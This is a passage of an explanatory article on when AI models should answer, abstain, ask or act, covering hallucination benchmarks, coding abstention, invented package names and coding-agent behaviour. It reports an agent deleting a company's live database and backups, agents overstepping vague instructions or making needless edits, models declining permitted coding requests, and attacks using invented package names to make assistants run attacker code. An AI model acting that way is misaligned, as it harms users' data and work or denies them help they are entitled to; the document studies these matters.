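No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 came first in business, and Grok 4 came first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis still compares models by domain, but it scales the scores within each domain from the worst model to the best. Its chart can help a user choose a model for a subject but doesn't show which subjects are hardest.

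### Did models learn more, or decline more?

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions. Models scored only 2 points lower on it on average, but Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores directly with the old ones. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

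A model can raise its index by giving more right answers or fewer wrong ones. The next table separates the two, using the launch results, the March 2026 and September editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and the current leaderboard. Where a page gives only two of the measures, the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
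|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Google* | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (new questions) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| *Anthropic* | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
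| Claude Fable 5.1 (new questions) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Google's first large gain came from answering more questions correctly. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its score mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. The model still hardly ever declined to answer. Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar gain in its own tests, where Gemini 3 Pro made 35 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory. On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 28 percent between the same two models.

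After that, nearly all of Google's improvement came from abstaining. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, while its right answers fell by less than one per hundred. That trade is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only 4 percent as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 4 Carbon then cut wrong answers to about 5 per hundred.

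By contrast, Anthropic's index score rose 38 points on the original questions between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, with 31 points coming from more right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones. The hallucination rate also rose, because there were far fewer questions that Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, and it attempted most of those instead of declining.

OpenAI seems to have improved its score both by getting more questions right and by giving fewer wrong answers. In April, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the questions right. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post quoting Artificial Analysis's figures, puts its hallucination rate at 86 percent, which implies about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-6 Astra led in September with an index of 44. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it can't have got more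 than about 65 percent right, and it therefore gave at most about 21 wrong answers per hundred. At least two-thirds of the gain in the index thus came from fewer errors.

Accuracy depends on guessing as well as knowledge, though, because a model that guesses more will get some of its guesses right, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on SimpleQA when told to guess. Some of Fable 5.1's lead over Carbon may come from such guesses, and Carbon may know some of the answers it withholds. Artificial Analysis doesn't make models answer the questions they declined, so these figures don't show how often models decline questions they could have answered correctly.

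The better of the two for a user depends on the penalty for an error. The table gives their scores per hundred questions, calculated from the figures above.

| Penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 | 0 |

Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 once a wrong answer does more than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Below that threshold, Fable 5.1 scores higher, so someone collecting leads to check in a library might reasonably prefer it. Carbon's score also stays above zero at penalties of 3 and 9, unlike those of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested without a consistency check. The questions were different, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

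Only about 7 percent of the answers Carbon gave were wrong. It may be very good at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Or it may be declining questions it has a better than even chance of answering correctly, which would lower its index.

### High marks for saying nothing

A model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation but note that no real model came close to declining everything, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42 percent of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model with 50 percent right and 50 percent wrong would score 25 instead of zero.

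Halving the penalty would change the ranking, but it isn't clear that the formula was at fault. A model that never answers does no good and no harm, so zero is a fair score for it. It ranked fourth because most of the other models gave wrong answers to these very hard questions more often than right ones. The leader now scores 54, so a score of zero no longer looks competitive.

The hallucination rate is much easier to misread. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1 percent. In March, models of roughly that size got between 1 and 7 percent of the questions right. A rate that low means the model declined to answer almost every question it didn't know, and a model this small knows very few of the answers.

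The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 30, for a hallucination rate of 50 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it will have 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 declined. It makes no new mistakes, and its selective risk falls from 43 to 33 percent, but its hallucination rate rises to 75 percent. Something similar happened with Anthropic's models.

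Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. Accuracy contributes up to 10 of the 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Carbon gets about 10.3 of these 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Splitting the measures still rewards not answering, since a model that never answered would get 5 points, slightly more than the 4.9 that GPT-5 would get from its launch results.

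### Models that declined half the questions

Abstaining can reduce wrong answers but make a model much less useful. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models to describe each in about 200 words. Each description had to include three particular details, which for the actor Robin Williams might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Many of the subjects were far more obscure than Williams.

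An automatic check first sorted the replies into those that declined, those that matched the subject and those that didn't match it. It agreed with human judges 79 percent of the time, so small differences mean little. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, except for the two smallest models, which Robertson and colleagues compare directly.

| Model | Declined | Description didn't match the subject | Description matched |
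|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 7% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 39% |

Llama and Gemma described the same share of subjects correctly, but Llama gave about half as many false descriptions because it declined instead. GPT-5 mini, however, gave 32 fewer matching descriptions per hundred than the older GPT-4.1 mini and only 18 fewer false ones. On these figures, GPT-5 mini is the better choice only if a false description does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a matching one does good. The case for GPT-5 mini is slightly stronger when details are counted, because its matching descriptions got 28 percent of the requested details wrong or left them out, against 38 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

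gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, got the worst of both. It declined more than half the questions, and half of its remaining descriptions were still false.

Most of this doesn't show up in the benchmark's own score, which gives a reply up to three points, one for each detail, and an abstention one point. GPT-5 mini scored 49.6 and GPT-4.1 mini 48.1, but roughly a third of GPT-5 mini's score came from declining. A model that always declined would score about 33, higher than six of the 25 models, including gpt-oss-20b.

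Robertson and colleagues treat abstention rates near 50 percent as over-abstention. That is plausible but unproven, because they didn't make the models answer the questions the models had declined. GPT-5 declined a fifth as often as GPT-5 mini, and the most likely reason is that a larger model has learned more facts.

They recommend "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells the user where to find the information. For the Arkansas farm, it could suggest searching for the judgment by the name of the case. A model with a search tool can look the fact up itself, so declining to answer from memory often delays the user by only a few seconds. Jackson and colleagues think that small, cautious models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may work well with search tools, since a model has to notice that it doesn't know something before it searches. Models that search still make mistakes,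 but Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than its predecessor on questions that call for a search.

### Medicine and law

In medicine and law, a wrong answer and no answer can both do serious harm. Suppose a nurse on a night shift asks for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does no harm, then under Chow's rule the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.9. But if the nurse has nobody else to ask, and the delay does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold falls to 0.7. In this invented example, the second threshold may seem alarmingly low for a drug dose. It follows from assuming that the nurse has no reference book, so the better remedy is to give the model one.

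Lawyers lose little when a model abstains, because they can usually look elsewhere, while invented precedents have cost them a lot of money. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had listed 1,598 American court cases with citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000. The article's 4.2 percent rate for Carbon doesn't match the 11 percent on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard, so its other figures also need some caution.

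A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, yet these citations reached the courts. An answer that is easy to check can still mislead users who don't check it. A model's threshold for abstaining should therefore depend on how often users check its answers, which is harder to measure than how easily they could check them.

A tenant without a lawyer who asks how many days they have to respond to an eviction notice may miss the deadline if the chatbot declines to answer and they look no further. A hedged answer that gives the likely period and the court office that can confirm it would help them more than a refusal or an unhedged one.

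Safety filters can also affect medical and biological questions. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 filters for sensitive topics in biology and cybersecurity. In the company's apps, an older Opus model answers requests that trigger a filter, and the app shows which model replied. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they arrange a fallback. Anthropic put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, so the filters probably catch some harmless questions. For those, an answer from a weaker model is more useful to the user than a refusal.

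### Facts about software

The software engineering questions in AA-Omniscience test recall rather than programming. One asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first allowed an empty list for one of a particular function's settings. The answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as wrong.

A programmer can't settle this by running the code once. They would have to install old versions one after another or search the release notes. A wrong version number could go unnoticed in a project's list of requirements until the program fails on someone else's computer. A model should treat this like the question about the Arkansas farm and abstain at about the same level of doubt.

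Another question is which type of error JavaScript produces when a program applies the "delete" operator to super.prop. This is also a fact about software, but a programmer can type a few lines and see the error. A wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, so a refusal saves the user almost nothing.

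## Writing code: when a tested guess is worth more than a refusal

A programmer can test a whole program much as they would test a guess about a JavaScript error. If a user asks for a script that renames holiday photos by date, they can copy ten photos into a spare folder, run the script there and check the file names. If the model has called a function that doesn't exist, the script will stop with an error message. The user can paste the message into the chat, and the model will often fix the mistake.

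In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Willison (2025) argued that invented functions do less harm than any other hallucination because running the code gives the user "a powerful form of fact checking for free". Coding agents do this checking themselves, running the code they write and correcting the errors in a loop.

A nearly correct answer is also worth more in programming than on a factual question. The Arkansas farm was in only one county, but thousands of scripts would rename the photos well enough. If the script puts the month before the year, the user has to change one line, whereas if the model replies that it doesn't know how to write the script, they have nothing to run or repair.

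Willison's claim covers invented functions and libraries but not ordinary bugs. Willison thinks the real risk comes from mistakes that the computer doesn't catch immediately, and neat code with good variable names can tempt a programmer to skip testing. The case for guessing therefore depends on how well the code is tested.

### What a guess is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Working code saves the user 30 minutes, and testing code takes one minute whether or not it works. If the model has probability p of writing working code, a guess saves 30p − 1 minutes on average. That is positive when p is above 1/30, so the answer threshold is about 3.3 percent.

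A user can also ask again when a program fails. If each try independently has a 30 percent chance of success, at least one of five programs will work 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A user who stops at the first success saves about 22 minutes on average, after subtracting the time spent testing.

Both results assume that the test catches every wrong program. Suppose instead that a share s of wrong programs pass, and that each of these later costs D minutes, perhaps because someone has to trace a fault in a month's accounts. If working code saves G minutes and a test takes c, a single guess pays when

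p > (c + sD) / (G + sD).

The table uses the same 30 minutes and one minute, with D set to 300.

| Share of wrong programs that pass the test | Answer threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 84% |

If the test misses a tenth of wrong programs, the threshold is about as high as on a quiz where a wrong answer loses one point. Asking again no longer helps, because every new program is another chance for a wrong one to get through. With a model that has a 30 percent chance of success, the user would lose 13 minutes on average with one try and about 32 minutes with up to five, and about 19 percent of the programs that passed would be wrong. Better tests would help this user far more than a more cautious model. If the test missed only 1 percent of wrong programs, guessing with a 30 percent chance of success would be worthwhile again.

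### When trying again stops helping

Real tries are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it every time. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had four small coding models write up to 50 programs for each of 378 short Python exercises. CodeLlama solved 46 percent of the exercises with a single program. With a 46 percent chance on every exercise, it would have solved practically all of them in 50 tries, but about 90 remained unsolved. The two best models left 45 to 50 exercises unsolved. On most exercises, a model either succeeded reliably or never succeeded.

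In the extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 30 percent always solves 30 percent of tasks and never solves the rest. Five tries then succeed 30 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. With a perfect test, guessing would still save the user about 5 minutes per task, because five failed tests take only 5 minutes. A sensible user would give up after a few failures but would still want the model to make a first attempt.

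Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, turn this into a rule for declining a task. They define H@k as the chance that k programs written for the same task are all wrong. If a sample of n programs contains c correct ones, the estimate is

H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct programs out of 10, for example, H@5 is 56/252, or 0.22. The model should decline when H@k is above a chosen limit, such as 0.8. That limit would suit the invented example quite well. Five tries cost at most 5 minutes and a success saves 30, so trying is worthwhile whenever H@5 is below about 0.83.

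To estimate this without a reliable set of tests, their system, CodeRefuser, has the model write several programs and its own test inputs. It runs each program on the inputs and groups the programs that give identical outputs. In one version, it abstains if no group is large enough. Some inputs will be invalid, and sound programs may handle them differently. Given a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence, for example, one may stop with an error and another may return 0. CodeRefuser therefore drops inputs that make the programs crash or disagree too widely. On average, its precision, the share of its refusals that were justified, was 26.5 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Zhou and colleagues found that methods that didn't run the code were not accurate enough.

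By the time CodeRefuser abstains, it has already written and run a batch of programs. With almost no extra computation, it could show users the most common one with a warning, so that they at least have a draft.

### Stopping at the first doubtful line

A model can also abstain on part of an answer. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, train models to stop where they would start to go wrong. For code, mathematics and medical questions, the method works as follows:

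1. Show the pretrained model four sample questions with answers, and have it answer a new one.
2. Split its answer into fragments. In code, each line is a fragment.
3. Have a larger model compare the fragments with a reference solution and find the first wrong one.
4. Replace that fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here".
5. Fine-tune the model on the shortened answers.

Statements in a biography don't depend on each other, so the method removes only the false ones from it. For all four subjects, developers can adjust the model's caution by taking five answers to each question and choosing which to shorten for training. Using the best of the five makes the model's answers fuller, and using the third best makes them more cautious. One training question is about the fraction of a rectangle covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious target answer stops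 after the triangle's area, while the boldest continues to the final answer, one half.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* measures correctness as the share of fragments in an answer that are right, and completeness as the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The second training method teaches the model to either answer a question in full or decline it entirely. In the last row, another language model compared answers from a HALT model at the middle setting with those of the base model. The figures are for Llama 3 70B.

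| | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness before fine-tuning | 31% | 54% | 84% | 59% |
| Combined score, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Combined score, answer fully or decline | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Combined score, HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Judge preferred HALT (ties excluded) | 66.0% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 41.8% |

Training the model to either answer fully or decline did by far the most damage on code. Three smaller models scored 0.05 or below, compared with 0.33 or 0.34 after ordinary fine-tuning, probably because few of their programs were entirely correct and so most of the training targets were refusals.

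HALT avoided that collapse, but by this measure it helped only with biographies, the subject the model knew least about. On code it scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. When completeness counts only what the pretrained model could already get right, HALT scored 0.83 on code and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.71. The first measure is closer to what matters to users, who want a finished program regardless of what the pretrained model could do.

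The judge's preferences follow the same order. The margin on biographies is too wide to be chance. The margin in each of the other three subjects could be chance, but across all three the judge chose the base model 188 times and HALT 149 times, which is less likely to be. A biography with half its facts missing is still usable as a short biography, but a program that breaks off at line 12 probably won't run, so the user can't easily test it, which is what made a guess worth having.

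The researchers also trained a single cautious model on all four subjects. Its average correctness was 87 percent, compared with 51 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives its completeness as 25 percent in one place, 53 percent in the abstract and 51 percent in the introduction. The 25 percent figure is absolute, meaning the model supplied a quarter of the fragments that full answers would need. The other two are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that the ordinarily fine-tuned model supplied just under half of the fragments.

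Per 100 fragments needed, then, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 48 right and 46 wrong, while HALT gave 25 right and 4 wrong. These figures are rough because they combine averages over four subjects. By this estimate, HALT is worthwhile if a wrong fragment does more than about 0.55 times as much harm as a right one does good. That condition seems easy to meet for the biography of an obscure saint but is much harder to meet for a script that the user is about to run.

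The scoring also makes flawed programs look worse than they are. HALT counts every line after the first mistake as wrong, although a programmer might fix that one line and keep the rest. The larger model judged the code by comparing it with a reference solution, without running it. It misplaced the first mistake by 1.14 lines on average in programs of about eight lines.

One variant of HALT suits code much better. The model hedges by writing the whole answer but labelling the first doubtful fragment and everything after it "Uncertain". Correctness rose about as much as with ordinary HALT when the researchers left out the labelled fragments, and the full answers were about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. A programmer could run the full program and, if it failed, start debugging at the first label. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* tested the variant on mathematics, medicine and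 code but not on biographies, where a model could pad its answer with any number of uncertain statements. It also didn't test whether the labels save programmers time.

### Programs that run and are wrong

Some wrong programs don't produce an error message. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe a task that requires comparing every pair of elements in a list. One program compared only neighbours, so it would give the right answer whenever the two elements that mattered were next to each other. Judging by the probabilities the model gave to the words of the program, it was about as confident in this version as in a correct one.

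Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 ways to predict whether a finished program would fail, and none had a ranking score above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks that use real software libraries, CodeLlama was more confident in its failures (0.956 on average) than in its successes (0.943). If it had kept only the quarter of its programs it was most confident in, every program it kept would have been wrong. On easier exercises, the same filter worked much better for some models, raising Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 66 to 80 percent.

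Adjusting the confidence figures afterwards helped less than the drop in Brier score suggests. On BigCodeBench, it lowered CodeLlama's score from 0.856 to 0.061, but CodeLlama solved only 6.5 percent of the tasks, so giving every program a 6.5 percent chance of being correct would also score about 0.061. The adjusted figures were well calibrated but almost useless for choosing between programs.

Prompting didn't make these models abstain reliably either. The researchers told them to write code only if they were more than 95 percent confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". When asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote one that checks whether it is the sum of two squares. The program gives the right answer for 5, which is both 9 − 4 and 4 + 1, but a user who tested it on 3 would discover the mistake, because 3 is 4 − 1 but not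 a sum of two squares.

All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 write far better code. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger models can more easily detect errors in their code. But a test checks only the cases someone thought to try, so the example of 5 and 3 applies to any model.

Security flaws are the worst case, because a program can have one and still do everything its user asked for. A login page may accept the right password and reject the wrong one, yet let in an attacker who types database code into the name field. If no ordinary test would catch the flaw, s is 1, and the threshold in the invented example rises to 91 percent. A model below that threshold can still help by writing the page and advising the user to have someone check how the page handles input. A second model could do the checking, though Bottman and Oblomkov's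 experiment showed that training can also teach a reviewer to call correct programs buggy.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people have published. Python programmers download them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Anyone can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. If a model invents a package name, the download usually fails and the user loses a minute. But a stranger may have registered that name and put malicious code under it, in which case running the program to see if it works does the damage.

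Willison (2024) describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models often recommended a package called "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong version of a real name. He published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of misled programmers was probably lower.

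*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of how often models name software packages that don't exist. The team generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when the team reran 500 of the prompts ten times, 43 percent of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore find out in advance which names are worth registering.

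Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | No usable code | Invented, of all packages named | Responses with an invented package | Same, counting only responses with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
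| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now invents packages about as often as the others, but the best rate has not improved since 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest responses with an invented package only because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests. When it did name packages, it invented more of them than any other model. If the requests it declined were about as risky as the rest, then for every hundred requests, declining prevented one invented package and left users without 31 programs. Churilov ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

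Churilov found that strangers had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so malware registered under one of these could reach customers of several companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the shared names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name.

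If about 3 percent of responses contain an invented package name, and about 1 percent of those names get registered, roughly 3 responses in 10,000 would lead a user to a stranger's package. This estimate assumes that all invented names are equally common, and many of the registrations may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Refusing to write programs would make the model much less useful in order to avoid a risk of that size. It makes more sense for the model to write the program and abstain only from naming packages it isn't sure of.

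A package name can be in the registry and still be the wrong package, so the usual advice to look it up there isn't enough. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, describes a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in 2012. The right one is "tabula-py". *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own computer and flagged as suspect 179 of the 823 package names they produced. About half of the suspect names were in the registry, as lookalikes or as names that someone had taken. It is safer to copy the install command from the project's own documentation, or to allow only packages from an approved list.

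A person who types the install command by hand has a chance to notice a strange package name, but a coding agent may install the package and run the program immediately. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used invented names to make popular AI assistants run an attacker's code. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) puts the number of vulnerable platforms at nine.

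## Coding agents: when to act, ask or leave the code alone

A coding agent working on a live project acts on its guesses. If a chatbot misunderstands which old files a user wants to remove, the user can read the suggested command and decide not to run it. An agent with the same misunderstanding may delete the files before anyone looks. Version control, which keeps earlier states of a project's code, can undo most bad edits, but it can't recall an email or restore a customer database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that year at PocketOS, a company whose system is used by car-rental businesses. An agent reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment.

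An agent can ask first, but questions take up the user's time. Suppose a question costs the user c minutes, and a wrong action costs D minutes, counting the time to notice it, undo it and do the job properly. If the answer would settle the matter, then by Chow's rule an agent with probability p of acting correctly should go ahead without asking when

p > 1 − c/D.

The table uses invented costs and assumes that a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time.

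| Wrong action | Cost D | Act without asking when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Misnames copies of photos in a spare folder | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Makes a bad edit that someone has to find and undo | 20 minutes | 75% |
| Deletes a live database | 5,000 minutes | 99.9% |

When the user can safely test a guess, the agent should guess rather than ask, because a wrong guess does little harm. For the database, it should ask unless it is almost certain that its guess is right.

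Asking helps only if the user thinks before answering. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. People who approve almost everything will probably approve some mistakes, so an agent that asks about every command takes up the user's time without giving much protection.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

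Sometimes the agent should neither act nor ask, because there is nothing to do. Bug reports often remain after the bug is gone, for example because a programmer fixed it while working on something else. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49 percent of bug reports. A report of a bug that no longer exists is a request with a false premise. The agent should confirm that the bug is gone and leave the code unchanged, because needless edits give other programmers more code to read and maintain.

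The researchers built a test called FixedBench from 200 real bug reports on popular Python projects. For each report, they applied the accepted fix to the code before giving the agent the report. Any change to the program itself counted as a failure, though agents could add tests, comments and documentation. In the main version, the fix was the latest entry in the project's history and the project's tests ran without any setup, so the agent could easily find out that the bug was gone.

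The five models still made needless edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the better models. The table shows how often each model left code alone when it was already fixed, and how often it repaired bugs that were still present. Most figures have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6: fixed code left alone | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs repaired | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed code left alone | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs repaired |
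|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

Telling GPT-5.4 mini that it could leave the code alone raised its correct abstentions from 60.5 to 88.5 percent, with no loss on real bugs. Telling it only to reproduce the bug and then fix it lowered them to 47.5 percent. That instruction presupposed that there was a bug.

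Logs of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest that it often changed the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. When told to reproduce the bug and fix it, the model recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. When it also had permission to make no changes, those figures were 81 and 80.5 percent. They are approximate because another model sorted the logs and made some mistakes, but the permission clearly had a much larger effect on whether Sonnet left the code alone than on whether it recognised that the bug was gone.

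When Sonnet had only the bug report and made needless edits, it usually fixed a similar problem that nobody had reported. In 47 percent of these runs, it made an edit that didn't change the program's behavior. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its correct abstentions by only about four points, which could be chance.

Gloaguen and colleagues think the likely cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Rewarding only successful edits doesn't teach an agent that leaving the code alone can be right, just as scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know".

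### Bugs that are only half fixed

Permission to leave the code alone hurts agents' performance when the bug is still there. For 150 of the reports, the researchers replaced the accepted fix with a failed attempt by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agents now needed to edit the code.

| | Sonnet 4.6: left broken code alone | Sonnet 4.6: repaired the bug | GPT-5.4 mini: left broken code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: repaired the bug |
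|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 70.7% | 8.7% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| With permission to make no changes | 81.3% | 6.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

Suppose a team gets 100 reports of fixed bugs and 100 of half-fixed ones. With the permission, GPT-5.4 mini would make 28 fewer needless edits but leave 16 more half-fixed bugs untouched. This is worthwhile unless leaving a half-fixed bug does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless edit. For Sonnet, the figure is about 1.5. Leaving a half-fixed bug could easily do that much harm if the agent says the bug is gone and the team closes the report. However, most of the edits the agents gave up would not have repaired the bug. Repairs fell by only two or three per hundred, which could be chance.

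The larger problem is that both agents left most of the broken code alone even without permission to do so. They had repaired 27 and 24 percent of the same bugs when the code contained no earlier attempt at a fix. A plausible but faulty fix evidently misled them, so some of their correct abstentions on fixed bugs may also have come from trusting the latest change without testing it properly. When the researchers removed the project's history and left the agents to set up the software themselves, Sonnet's correct abstentions on fixed bugs fell from 65 to 50 percent and GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.5 to 52.5 percent. With permission to leave the code alone, they still reached 73 and 85 percent, so they could check the code without those clues when the instructions encouraged it.

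A single sentence of instructions made the agents more likely to treat a bug as gone, whether or not it was. Similarly, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones.

### Vague orders to powerful tools

Instructions for running a system are often vaguer than bug reports. For example, someone might tell an agent to delete "the old one" when several things fit that description. Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 routine system jobs, such as deleting stale branches (separate lines of work on the same code), restarting a service or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how exactly it identified the target and whether a mistake would affect only a test system or a shared one. The agents worked in sealed copies of the systems and could run any command without approval.

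A program compared each system before and after the run. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. If the agent took no action, another model classified its reply as a question, a refusal or a deferral. In a deferral, the agent only analysed the problem or described a plan. The table gives percentages of all runs. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands.

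| Harness and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

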